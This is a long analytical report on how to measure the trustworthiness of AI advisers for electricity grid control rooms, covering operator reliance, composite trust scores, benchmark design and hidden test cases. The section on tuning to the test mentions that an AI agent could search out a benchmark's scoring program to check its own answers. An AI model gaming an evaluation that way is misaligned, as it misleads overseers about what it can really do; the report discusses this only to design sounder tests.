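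Explanations from a model don't reliably help operators tell when to rely on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence. An AI that recommends switching actions could therefore be more dangerous if it gives a fluent reason for a bad action than if it gives none.

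Making people think before they see the AI's answer has worked better. Raees and Papangelis list such methods, along with second opinions, among those that improved reliance. The one study they list on showing people the AI's uncertainty found no effect. This matters for grid companies that use calibrated probabilities, because a correct warning of a 10% risk helps only if the operator acts on it. A control room could ask operators to write down their own plan before they see the model's, at least for decisions about the next day, but doing so five minutes before an overload would waste time.

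It is unclear how well these findings apply to grids. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. The studies averaged about 309 participants, far more than any grid study, but a trained operator may be better than a member of the public at spotting bad advice, or may be more confident and therefore harder to correct.

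Rejecting too much advice is also a problem, though Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid less attention to it. *GridOptions Tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* reports that the tool's plans significantly improve on the strategies operators already knew. If that holds in daily use, an operator who always prefers a familiar plan will leave lines more heavily loaded than necessary.

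Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An operator who lets the adviser find every switching action for two years may no longer be able to find one without it. The loss would not show in everyday results while the adviser works, and those results would probably look better than before. Raees and Papangelis report that studies rarely measure this loss of skill.

A grid company could do so by having operators solve similar simulated problems without the tool, once before it goes live and then every six months:

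loss of skill = time needed without the tool now − time needed without the tool before it went live

If the typical time operators take to solve a problem without the adviser rises from 12 minutes to 20, and the deadline is 15, they can no longer replace the adviser when it fails, even though they are still allowed to overrule it. The company should also count unsolved problems, because an operator who gives up quickly records a short time. Operators could also improve. Marot and colleagues suggest that an agent can surprise operators with actions they would not normally take, and that operators can learn the successful ones.

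### When a questionnaire and a test disagree

Asking operators whether they trust the model takes less work than all this, and it can uncover real problems, such as ACAT's use of numbers instead of names. But their answers are only opinions about the model. In the ACAT pilot, the participant rated how far he agreed that the tool analyses problems consistently, which he could judge only from the few cases he had seen.

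People's ratings of themselves can be just as inaccurate. The participant gave his own performance the highest possible mark in every scenario, although several ended with some grid limits still violated. In one case, he found a complete solution in the study software but skipped a step on the simulated live grid because he was confident he didn't need it. He rated his workload nearly the same with and without the tool, but his heart measurements suggested more effort with it in at least three scenarios.

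One could try to measure trust and trustworthiness separately and subtract one from the other. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this continuously. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much the user trusts the system and one for how trustworthy the system is:

gap = human trust score − machine trustworthiness score

Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law. The human score came mostly from whether they accepted each answer and partly from their ratings. The machine score used an observer's judgement of how serious each flaw or improvement was. A large positive gap between the two scores is supposed to indicate over-trust, and a large negative one under-trust.

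All 15 sessions began in "under-trust", before anyone had asked the chatbot a question, although the participants had said they were fairly inclined to trust it. The gap came from comparing a starting machine score of 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, with human scores that averaged 0.658 and came from a questionnaire about the participants' opinions.

During the sessions, the researchers deliberately made the chatbot's answers worse. In 16 of 25 such cases, the human trust score did not change. The participants may have missed the flaws, or they may have noticed them and still found the answer acceptable, and the scores don't show which. The machine score was not an independent measure of quality, because it depended on an observer's judgement. Ding and colleagues warn that a gap between the human and machine scores may come from incompatible measurements as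 much as from misplaced trust.

The same mistake would be easy to make in a control room. TenneT's operators gave GridOptions a trust score of 69.2 on a questionnaire. If tests showed that 90% of its plans were safe, the difference of about 21 would not show that the operators trusted it too little, because questionnaire points and percentages of safe plans are different units.

Before a simulator session, a company could ask each operator to estimate how many of the next 100 recommendations will be safe, then compare the estimates directly with the test result. If the operators expect 95 and simulations confirm only 80, they overestimate the model's reliability by 15 percentage points. The estimates would not show how operators respond to a particular recommendation, since someone who expects five unsafe ones may still accept all 20. To measure that, the company would have to show operators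 the unsafe recommendations and count how many they accept.

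## Can the separate measures be combined into one trust score?

Tests with operators add more figures to those for calibration, robustness and updates. A buyer comparing two products could have percentages, megawatts and minutes for each, with neither product better on every measure. Several research groups combine such figures into a single trust score, but the choice of weights and scales can decide which product scores higher.

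### How a composite score works

One of the more detailed examples comes from Confiance.ai, a research programme of the French government and large companies. It was the scoring system for a 2025 contest in which software had to judge from photographs whether welds on car bodies were sound. According to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025), the French research institute organised the contest with support from the carmaker Renault. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* tests six attributes and combines the results in four steps:

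1. Normalise: convert every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and combine the measurements for each attribute.
2. Rescale: stretch or compress each attribute's scale so that a poor entry gets about 0.1 and a good one about 0.9.
3. Weight: multiply each attribute's score by its share of the total.
4. Add the six products.

Between the poor and the good result, the rescaling follows a straight line:

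rescaled score = 0.1 + 0.8 × (result − poor result) / (good result − poor result)

| Attribute | Weight | Test on weld photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Ordinary photographs, including the cost of errors and the time taken |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the stated probabilities are calibrated and useful |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Blurred, rotated, shifted, darker or brighter photographs |
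| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.20 | Photographs that do not show the weld clearly enough to judge |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Types of weld missing from the training data |
| Drift | 0.05 | Photographs that gradually get worse |

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on Confiance.ai's method, concedes that trustworthiness can't be measured in the strict sense, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with, as a metre rule provides for length. The total score in their method expresses the preferences of the people who set it up.

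Those preferences first affect the choice of attributes. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* includes integrity, meaning that changes to a model must be traceable and verifiable. Confiance.ai's weld score includes neither integrity nor operator control. Two vendors could therefore each advertise a trust score of 80 for products that were tested on different attributes.

### Two advisers, two possible winners

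Suppose a grid company uses the weld contest's weights to choose between two switching advisers:

| Attribute | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The other four attributes | 0.50 in total | 0.90 each | 0.75 each |
| **Total** | 1.00 | **0.775** | **0.765** |

Model A gets the higher score, although it might recommend a harmful action without warning the first time two particular lines are out together. In a weighted sum, strengths elsewhere can make up for any weakness. A model that scored zero on unfamiliar inputs and perfectly on everything else would get 0.80, more than either A or B.

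If the company moves 0.05 of the weight from performance to detecting unfamiliar inputs, B wins by 0.7625 to 0.7375. Moving 0.015 would be enough to change the winner. Under the original weights, a gain of 0.067 in performance offsets a loss of 0.1 in detecting unfamiliar inputs. A company whose physics software checks every recommendation might accept that tradeoff. A company without such a check probably should not. Testing the models cannot determine whether the tradeoff is acceptable for either company.

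The choice of scale can also change the winner. The weld protocol measures the chance that the software rates a random unfamiliar photograph as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the grid company uses the same measure and treats 0.5 as poor and 0.9 as good, A's score of 0.20 corresponds to a result of 0.55, and B's 0.75 to a result of 0.825. If the company instead treats 0.85 as good, the same results become scores of 0.21 and 0.84, and B wins by 0.784 to 0.778.

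A gap this small may also be due to chance. If every attribute score has a typical error of 0.03, and the errors are independent, the difference between the two totals has a typical error of 0.02. That error would be larger if the errors within each model's scores tended to go in the same direction. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the correlations between the component measures along with the total. It also found that uncertainty depends on the model and on the rule for combining the measures.

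In June 2025, the weld contest's organisers adjusted the weights and scales in its scoring formula after checking how invented entries scored, such as one that called every weld good. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the formula until the contest's second phase. Checking that useless entries score badly is sensible, but totals from before and after the change are not comparable. The published protocol also contradicts itself on calibration, because the text gives defective welds 80% of the weight while the formula gives them 20%.

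### When speed made up for accuracy

A contest for power-grid models shows how badly a weighted sum can go wrong. In 2024, IRT SystemX and the transmission company RTE invited entrants to build learned models that estimate power flows faster than conventional physics software. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) reports how the total score was weighted: 40% for speed, 30% for results with one line out of service, and 30% for results with two nearby lines out, a condition absent from the training data.

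One entry got no points for accuracy but full marks for speed. Its total of 47.65 was higher than the official third-place entry's 41.79, and the organisers had to remove it by hand. If speed had counted for 50% and the other two parts for 25% each, this entry would have won the contest with about 56 points, against 55 for the actual winner.

The conventional solver that supplied the correct answers scored 60.2 in the final comparison, below the winner's 64.2, because it earned almost nothing for speed. That ranking is reasonable for a contest about speed, but it would make no sense as a measure of trustworthiness, since no entry could be more accurate than the solver that defined the correct answers.

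The contest also turned each measurement into points, which hid some differences and exaggerated others. For the current on a line, an average error below 2% earned two points, an error between 2% and 5% earned one, and anything higher earned none. An error of 4.9% therefore earned the same as 2.1%, while 5.1% earned no points. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that the second and third entries came close to the winner on one physical law but received no points for it.

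### Making a composite score safer

A minimum score for accuracy would have excluded the useless entry automatically. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, has a rule of this kind. It calculates a weighted sum of ten scores but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. A similar cap for unfamiliar inputs would reduce model A's total to 0.30, well below B's. Someone still has to choose the minimum, preferably before seeing the results, and the cap doesn't affect a model that scores just above it.

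Minimums are essential when no gain elsewhere can make up for a failure. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* states that the software must never classify a defective weld as good. But the contest's cost table sets the cost of a missed defect at 3,000 and that of a false alarm at 30, so software that misses one more defect still scores better if it avoids more than 100 false alarms. A grid company that assigned a cost to N-1 violations would allow the same kind of trade-off.

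Once a model passes the minimums, a company can set the weights by consequence. Suppose its grid enters 100 unfamiliar states a year, and the models' scores are the shares they recognise. A misses 80 of these states and B misses 25. If A's better performance saves €600,000 a year in redispatch, B is the better choice whenever a missed state costs more than about €10,900 on average:

break-even cost = 600,000 / (80 − 25) ≈ €10,900

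Engineers can discuss that figure using past incidents and simulations, but they would have much less evidence for deciding whether the weight should be 0.20 or 0.25.

Data can sometimes replace the choice of weights. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) gives each emissions estimate a trust score from 0 to 100. It trains a second model to predict the size of the error from four signals, including how far the input is from the training data. This approach could work for demand forecasts, because the company soon learns the true demand. But it can't determine how many megawatts of forecast error are as bad as an unauthorised update.

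A weighted sum also assumes that the attributes are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of attributes. All six of A's attributes reach 0.20, five reach 0.90, and only performance reaches 0.95. With the original weights, the method gives the same total as before:

0.20 × 1 + (0.90 − 0.20) × 0.8 + (0.95 − 0.90) × 0.3 = 0.775

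Here 0.8 is the combined weight of the five attributes other than detection of unfamiliar inputs. A company might decide that those five are worth only 0.5 if the model can't recognise unfamiliar states. A's total would then fall to 0.565, while B's would stay at 0.765. But six attributes require weights for 62 combinations, and few buyers would be able to check them.

The simplest improvement is to publish all the scores, so that each buyer can apply its own weights. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "measurement tree", which shows a total and all the results beneath it. In the paper's pilot, the total was the worst result from three kinds of test. A meal-planning assistant had a risk of 6.30 out of 10 in scripted tests, 3.39 when people tried to make it fail, and 2.80 in ordinary use. Its total was therefore 6.30, whereas an average would have been 4.16.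 The 6.30 came from a small sample, so using the worst result can also magnify chance results.

Greenberg and colleagues do not yet use their trees to rank models. Under their mathematical rule, one model is ahead of another only if it does at least as well on every branch. Neither A nor B meets that condition, so the grid company would have to decide which model's weaknesses it can manage.

### Methods without a total

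Some methods describe trustworthiness without adding up scores. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents one, developed mainly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. An expert rates a system for a particular task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system must meet all the criteria for a level to reach it. The table shows the paper's two worked examples: an older version of ChatGPT answering questions about nuclear science, and PhaseNet, a model that detects earthquake signals in Italy.

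| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The first dimension rates how well people know the system's performance, whatever that performance is. PhaseNet reached level 3 because researchers had measured it on the right task and estimated the uncertainty. They expect it to find 80% of the signals, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT had done well on general science tests, but nobody had tested it systematically on this task. Similarly, a demand forecaster with a 6% error measured on the buyer's own grid could get a higher level than one with a 2% error measured only on other grids. The buyer therefore needs the error figures as well as the levels.

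Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are somewhat subjective, so two companies might rate the same model differently. *Benchmarking Trust* checks its trust metric for this problem by having different users apply it to the same models and data. Grid companies could test the maturity levels the same way before relying on comparisons between companies.

E-TAI, a framework for the energy sector, lists risks and safeguards under seven requirements from the EU's ethics guidelines, such as human oversight, privacy and technical robustness (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*, 2024). In each round of development, the team identifies the main risks, chooses safeguards and fills in the EU's self-assessment questionnaire. Nine pilot projects used E-TAI to develop 19 services. This shows that teams can use it, but Pelekis and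 colleagues do not report whether the services became more reliable.

The questionnaire can draw attention to problems that a performance test would miss, such as smart-meter data that reveal a household's habits. It is less useful for judging a switching adviser, because E-TAI treats technical robustness mainly as resistance to cyberattacks. Two companies could also both answer that a person oversees the model, even if one company's operators have 30 minutes to find an alternative and the other's have two minutes.

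A safety case goes further by requiring a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) proposed assessing trust in AI through risk management and an assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of argument.

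For a switching adviser, the main claim might be that using it does not make overloads more likely. To support that claim, the company would have to show that physics software checks each action, the model recognises unfamiliar states, operators can take over in time, and every update passes a regression test. Model A would fail on unfamiliar states, and its excellent performance on ordinary days would not make up for that. But the company could still justify using A if it showed that the physics check reliably blocks dangerous recommendations in those states. A score for the model alone could not reflect that safeguard.

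Safety cases can be wrong, especially when the people preparing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because its preparers had assumed the aircraft was safe. A grid company would therefore need independent reviewers to look for flaws in the argument, and small companies may struggle to pay for them.

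| Method | What grid companies could compare | What they could not compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia maturity model | How thoroughly each company has tested a model for the same task | Which model performs better |
| E-TAI | Which risks each company considered and which safeguards it chose | How well the safeguards work |
| Safety case | The arguments, assumptions and evidence for similar uses | Models in a simple ranking |

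### When a single score is useful

A company choosing among bids from five vendors has to weigh their strengths and weaknesses somehow. Without a formula, the purchasing committee still gives some criteria more weight than others, but nobody else can check how. EU rules generally require grid companies that buy through formal tenders to publish the weights of their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria later to suit a favourite vendor.

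A fixed formula also makes it harder for vendors to advertise only their best results, as vendors A and B did with their demand forecasts. It can encourage developers to work on attributes they might otherwise neglect. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the weld contest's trust score rose from 30 to 85 over a few months and more than a thousand submissions. Some of that increase may come from entrants learning how to score well on the formula, but a developer given six separate targets might have ignored the difficult ones.

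A combined score is also reasonable for public reporting. Few customers would read a safety case, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues chose their points system partly to make results easier for non-experts to read. A public rating can be simple without hiding a serious weakness. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives cars up to five stars, and each rating requires a minimum score in every area of safety.

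Such a rating would make sense only among grid models that do the same task. A buyer could use the stars to narrow the list of products, then examine the separate results and test the remaining candidates on its own grid.

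## What would a benchmark have to contain, and how much of it exists?

A buyer can compare the results behind a star rating only if all the vendors took the same test. No public benchmark for grid models appears to have all the parts such a test needs, but researchers have built many of those parts separately, mostly since 2025.

### The task and the grid

The organisers of a benchmark have to define the model's task and its operating domain (the conditions under which it will be used), because a score means little for a use that nobody tested. "Relieve congestion" is too vague a task. A testable one would be "recommend an action that prevents an overload that is forecast for the next hour and still meets the N-1 rule". The operating domain would limit, for example, how many lines may already be out of service and how many readings may be missing.

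A benchmark for congestion forecasts should probably score predictions of both ordinary loads and overloads. Kok and colleagues, who work on a European metrology project called GridData, point out that operators mainly need to know whether to act, when, and how large the overload will be, although the predicted load is the obvious thing to check. But a benchmark that scored only the overloads could favour models that predict ordinary loads badly.

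All entrants also need the same grid and data. Much of this exists for load forecasting. Alliander has published its 55 series of load measurements with the weather forecasts, electricity prices and usage profiles that a model needs as inputs. The open-source forecasting software OpenSTEF now includes a tool for testing models on past data.

Detailed network data are much scarcer, so researchers often use small standard grids. *Enhanced Validation Methods and Benchmark* (Kamsamrong, 2025) describes shared test models from the European project ERIGrid 2.0, and notes that existing reference models suit particular small experiments but are hard to scale up to real systems. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented the data for *PowerBench* because real operating data are confidential. Their data set has 761 devices, more than 13 million hourly records and 24,939 documents. They generated the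 documents from the same equipment records and readings, so a fault report matches the meter readings.

Companies could also take part in a benchmark without handing over their data. *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes EnerTEF, a European network with five main test sites. A model can train at several sites that exchange only its learned numbers, not the raw data. The sites also have digital twins, simulations that stay synchronised with real equipment. EnerTEF's three trials covered hydropower forecasts, distribution networks and the use of solar power in municipal buildings, but none tested advice for a transmission control room.

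The benchmark would need a further rule for switching advisers, because a vendor usually has to retrain them for each grid. The organisers could give every vendor the same unfamiliar grid and two months to prepare. The results would show how well each vendor's method adapts to a new grid, but a buyer would still have to test the finished product on its own grid.

### Scenarios and hidden cases

A random sample of operating hours would contain too few emergencies. If two important lines are out together for ten hours a year, 1,000 randomly chosen hours will include about one such hour. A benchmark therefore needs separate groups of ordinary, stressed and rare scenarios, with separate results for each, because ordinary cases would dominate a single average.

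AI4REALNET, the EU project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has 12 scenarios, an average of four per sector. Each scenario can include many simulated days, but four kinds of situation is a small number when grid operators have to deal with storms, heatwaves, faulty meters and maintenance.

Near misses, events that almost meet the definition of a fault, are also useful. Without them, a model could find every fault by raising an alarm at anything unusual. Wang and colleagues added both faults and near misses to their invented readings.

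Some cases have to stay secret, or vendors could train their models on the answers. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, shows how to do this without hiding the method. The benchmark has 41 kinds of engineering task, such as calculating fault currents and restoring supply after a fault. A public program creates new cases in four steps:

1. Take a published case and redraw its numbers, using a secret seed that determines all the random choices.
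2. Check that a reference program can solve the new case and that the scoring program accepts the solution.
3. Check that no small change to the solution gets a higher score.
4. If any check fails, draw again.

Anyone can inspect the program, but only someone with the seed knows which cases it will create. In a trial, it produced 328 solvable cases, eight for each task, and the eight were distinct for all but one task.

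A benchmark's answers can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's hidden cases, three AI agents correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the scoring program marked all three wrong. Its code for determining which sensors would register the fault contained an error, and the reference program had the same error because it used the same code. Trashchenkov recommends inspecting any case that every model fails in the same way. This becomes less informative as cases get harder and genuine failures become more common, so developers should also check the answers with independently written software.

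### What to compare the model with

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and a weak comparison can mislead. When Mylonas and colleagues searched for dangerous pairs of line outages, choosing pairs at random found 8% of the worst ones, and choosing lines at the most connected points of the network found none. GPT-5.5 found 30%, but the simple rule based on heavily loaded lines easily beat it. The organisers should therefore include the best conventional method they can find as a comparison.

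One of the four sites of AI-EFFECT, another European test network, plans to do this. Dognini explains in *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* that the German site, led by the research organisation Fraunhofer, will compare AI with traditional engineering methods for relieving congestion on distribution grids. The site will use a laboratory model that staff can rearrange to resemble different networks.

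Human baselines are rarer. Neither Mylonas and colleagues nor Trashchenkov compared the models with engineers. An adviser that solves 80% of cases could help a lot if operators solve 60% on their own, but not if they solve 95%. If 20 operators each work through 30 cases at ten minutes per case, the test takes 100 hours of their time, so a human baseline might have to cover only a small share of the hidden cases.

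### The measures in AI4REALNET and GridData

A benchmark also needs measures for each attribute, and AI4REALNET has the largest set, with 62 indicators. According to CORDIS, the AI4REALNET protocol assesses technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and people. The best-documented grid indicators are measures of robustness and resilience, such as lost reward and recovery time, which Tjhay and colleagues developed for switching advisers. The AI4REALNET protocol also measures operators' workload, trust and user experience.

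The project is also developing software that estimates an operator's stress and mental performance from physiological measurements in real time. This could help a company spot overload that an operator doesn't report in a questionnaire.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns that will produce all the results. The CORDIS report, which covers the project up to September 2025, describes the protocol but gives no campaign results. In *AINETUS*, a presentation on the project's software, Bessa planned to connect the parts at RTE in April 2026 and issue the last release in March 2027, when the project ends. Until results appear, the 62 indicators are a detailed test plan and can't show which assistant is better.

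GridData, which runs from June 2025 to May 2028, covers congestion forecasts and the detection of frequency events, slow electrical oscillations, poor power quality and equipment faults. Its draft framework has ten elements, most of which Kok and colleagues illustrate with congestion forecasting.

| Element | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Input quality | Whether the accuracy of the inputs changes. Even correcting a faulty meter can hurt a model that learned from its errors |
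| Input distribution | Whether the inputs resemble the training data, for example when forecast winds are stronger than any in it |
| Training data | Whether the data include all relevant situations and account for overloads that staff prevented |
| Explainability | Whether physically irrelevant data affect the forecast |
| Quantity and metrics | Whether the score reflects what operators need, including the cost of missed overloads |
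| Past performance | Results by season, weather, time of day and type of network point |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs affect the output, and influences missing from the data, such as snow or a televised match |
| Worst case | Small changes in the inputs that cause large errors |
| Simulated data | Whether the model finds the right answer when the true probabilities are known |
| Software development | Version control, records of known problems and automated tests |

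The framework rests on the argument that one test can't validate a model of this kind. A fixed algorithm that calculates how fast the frequency is changing can pass a test against known answers and will keep giving the same answers. A congestion forecaster takes in two weeks of past loads, about ten weather variables and electricity prices, so it gets a new combination of inputs every day, and the company may also retrain it. A successful test shows that one version worked on one set of inputs, which Kok and colleagues call useful but insufficient. Several elements of the framework, such as the checks on input data, therefore continue after the model goes live.

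The argument is convincing, but the framework does not yet set pass marks. The project team expects to publish full test reports by the time the project ends in May 2028. INRIM, Italy's national metrology institute, also lists guides to good practice among the project's goals.

### Language models on grid tasks

Benchmarks for language models have advanced faster. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 200 hand-written questions covering calculations, network layout, violated limits, false assumptions and missing information. PowerBench instead has models search records and reports, with up to 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question.

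| Benchmark | Task | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 200 engineering questions, without tools | 73.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 questions that require searching records | 74.2% |
| Mylonas and colleagues | Find the 20 most dangerous pairs of outages | 30% |
| Trashchenkov | 41 small engineering tasks, hidden cases | 100% |

These scores can't form a single ranking, because the tasks and tools differ. GPT-5.5 scored the 30% in the table but averaged 99.5% on Trashchenkov's hidden cases when working through the coding program Codex, so a vendor could truthfully quote either result. Trashchenkov's cases use networks of only a few buses, and each can be solved by a direct calculation or a small optimisation. The search for outages requires planning how to use 80 checks on 1,035 pairs.

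The software around a model also affects its score. On Trashchenkov's public cases, GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 with one program and 0.44 with another. A grid benchmark should therefore test the whole product and report its version, not only the name of the language model.

The models tested on PS-HalluBench were particularly weak when information was missing. Across all ten models, 78% of responses were correct when the question could be answered, but only 41% when it lacked essential information. An assistant with this weakness might declare a planned outage safe without knowing which other lines are out.

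Chowdhury and colleagues also report the uncertainty of their results. GPT-5.4 did best at finding violated limits, with 62.5%, but on only 40 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 76%. The study asked each model each question only once, so the interval doesn't include variation between repeated answers. Trashchenkov likewise ran each agent once on one hidden case per task, and calls a ranking based on 41 cases statistically fragile.

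*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests another skill that grid assistants need, turning written requests into optimisation programs. Experts supplied the correct code for its 121 test cases, so the benchmark can detect a program that runs but solves the wrong problem.

The models in these tests are no longer the newest, so the scores probably understate what current products can do. The questions will stay useful longer than the rankings, at least until models solve nearly all of them.

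### Updates, operators and an independent body

A benchmark result should apply only to the version tested. After an update, the organisers need the old hidden cases to count negative flips, which are mistakes that the previous version did not make. They also need new hidden cases for the overall score, in case the vendor has learned something about the old ones. None of the four language-model benchmarks sets out such a routine for updates, although the case generator would make new cases easy to create.

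Tests with operators need a realistic control room. AI-EFFECT's Dutch site is extending one at Delft University of Technology, in collaboration with TenneT. Dognini describes plans for synthetic grids, detailed real-time simulation and studies of how people work with AI. Researchers there could give operators unsafe advice and count how often they reject it in time. The 2021 trust competition could not measure this because it had no human operators.

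A benchmark also needs someone to keep the seeds, run the tests and publish bad results. A vendor has an obvious reason not to publish them, and a grid company that helped develop a model may have one too.

Kok and colleagues suggest that national metrology institutes could validate grid models. Two of the four researchers work at VSL, the Dutch institute, which stands to gain from that role. The proposal is still sensible, because these institutes already check measuring equipment that buyers and sellers both rely on. The AI Act lets providers of grid models assess themselves, so demand for independent tests would have to come from buyers, regulators or a change in the law.

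### An example of a benchmark entry

The entry below is an illustration for a congestion-relief assistant. The numbers are invented, and no standards body has proposed them.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend an action that removes an overload forecast for the next hour. A control-room operator decides |
| Operating domain | One named grid, up to two lines out of service, demand at 40–100% of the yearly peak, at most 5% of readings missing |
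| Hidden scenarios | 1,000 ordinary, 600 stressed, 300 rare, and 100 outside the operating domain |
| Comparison | The best conventional search program with the same time limit, and ten operators on 60 of the cases |
| Unsafe recommendations | At most 3 in the ordinary cases, 9 in the stressed cases and 7 in the rare cases |
| Calibration | In each group, the average stated chance of success is within 3 percentage points of the share of actions that work |
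| Unfamiliar states | Warnings in at least 90 of the 100 cases outside the domain, and at most 19 false warnings in the other 1,900 |
| Operator control | Operators reject at least 36 of 40 planted unsafe recommendations in time, over six months of simulator training |
| Updates | New test for every version, with no new unsafe recommendations in the old rare cases |
| Report | Every result with its 95% confidence interval, the version's hash and the results of the comparison methods. No total score |

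The limits on unsafe recommendations allow for chance. With 3, 9 and 7 errors, the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are below 1%, 3% and 5%, respectively. An assistant that made 12 errors in the 300 rare cases would fail because, although its measured error rate would be 4%, its true rate could be almost 7%.

A company without physics software to check each recommendation would want stricter limits and need more cases to test them. Even zero errors in 300 rare cases could not show, at this level of confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. The operator test is even less precise, since rejecting 36 of 40 gives an interval from 77% to 96%.

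### Tuning to the test and simulated grids

Vendors may tune their models to any benchmark that matters. Hidden cases prevent a model from memorising answers, but a vendor could use a public case generator to create a million practice cases. This is harmless if the generator covers the situations that occur on real grids, because the practice also prepares the model for real operations. But if every simulated storm disconnects exactly two lines, a model may learn to handle only such storms. The organisers could keep some kinds of scenario secret and add new ones based on recent incidents.

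Vendors can also gain an advantage by making repeated attempts. If a vendor submits 20 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average. The organisers should limit the number of attempts and publish all the results.

An AI agent might also find the scoring program and use it to check its own answers. Trashchenkov removes the answers from the task files and runs each agent in a separate folder, but acknowledges that an agent could still find the program if it searched hard enough. A competition with money at stake would need stronger isolation.

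The agents scored at least as well on Trashchenkov's hidden cases as on the public ones, so there was no sign of tuning to the public cases. But the benchmark was new and developers had had little chance to train on it, so the comparison will be more informative after a few years.

The other objection is that simulated grids are too simple. Kok and colleagues warn that a method may perform much worse in practice than in simulation, because simulated data are usually simpler than real data. Training and testing in the same simulator can add to the problem, and LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software, describes Grid2Op as an environment for both. Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line only after several steps, so a model could learn to leave lines overloaded until just before they would be disconnected. On a real grid, the protective equipment might react sooner.

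Organisers can reduce this problem by testing on a second simulator and by adding meter errors, delays and missing readings recorded on real grids. They can mostly use real data for load forecasts, but simulations are still useful because their designers know the true probability of each simulated load, which nobody knows for real loads. Kok and colleagues suggest starting with a simple wave and random noise, then gradually making the data more realistic.

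A clean simulation is also better at exposing bad advisers than at approving good ones. An adviser whose recommendations overload lines when every reading is correct is unlikely to do better with faulty meters. Passing the simulation justifies a trial in shadow operation, where the adviser will be exposed to the faults that the simulation left out.

### Water, rail and telecoms

Other infrastructure could reuse much of the test procedure. AI4REALNET already applies one evaluation framework to grids, railways and air traffic, with a different simulator for each. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that making AI agents trustworthy is the same problem in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks. They propose a shared framework modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and the car industry.

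This argument is persuasive for procedures, since a water company also needs hidden test cases, a conventional method to compare against and tests with its operators. If a model gives bad advice about a pump, the company has to know which version was running, who approved it and how to restore the previous one. An update record with this information would also work for a railway or a telephone network.

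Physical limits differ between types of infrastructure. A grid model has to stay within line ratings and voltage limits, a water model has to maintain pressure and water quality, and a railway model has to keep trains apart. For communication networks, *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (2025) measures delays, lost data packets and reduced throughput during attacks. It also calculates resilience from the area under a performance curve, much as Tjhay and colleagues do for grids, but nobody can convert lost network traffic into lost reward on a simulated grid.

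Time scales differ too. A full water tank can give staff hours to correct a bad pump decision, so they would easily meet a 15-minute limit for taking over. A communication network may redirect traffic in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to review each decision, so a test of human control would have to measure how quickly staff can switch the model off and return to fixed rules.

The consequences of error affect the pass marks most. A data network can often resend a lost packet, but a grid company can't undo a hospital's power outage. Stopping a train causes delays but is usually safe, whereas a grid has no comparable way to pause. One bad recommendation in 100 might therefore be acceptable for routing video traffic but far too many for disconnecting power lines.

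## How could trust scores be checked against what happens on the grid?

Simulators and hidden test cases show how a model behaves in a test, but a grid company that buys a higher-scoring model also expects fewer overloads or lower costs. A trust score is valid if higher-scoring models lead to better operational outcomes on grids that the score's designers did not use to develop it.

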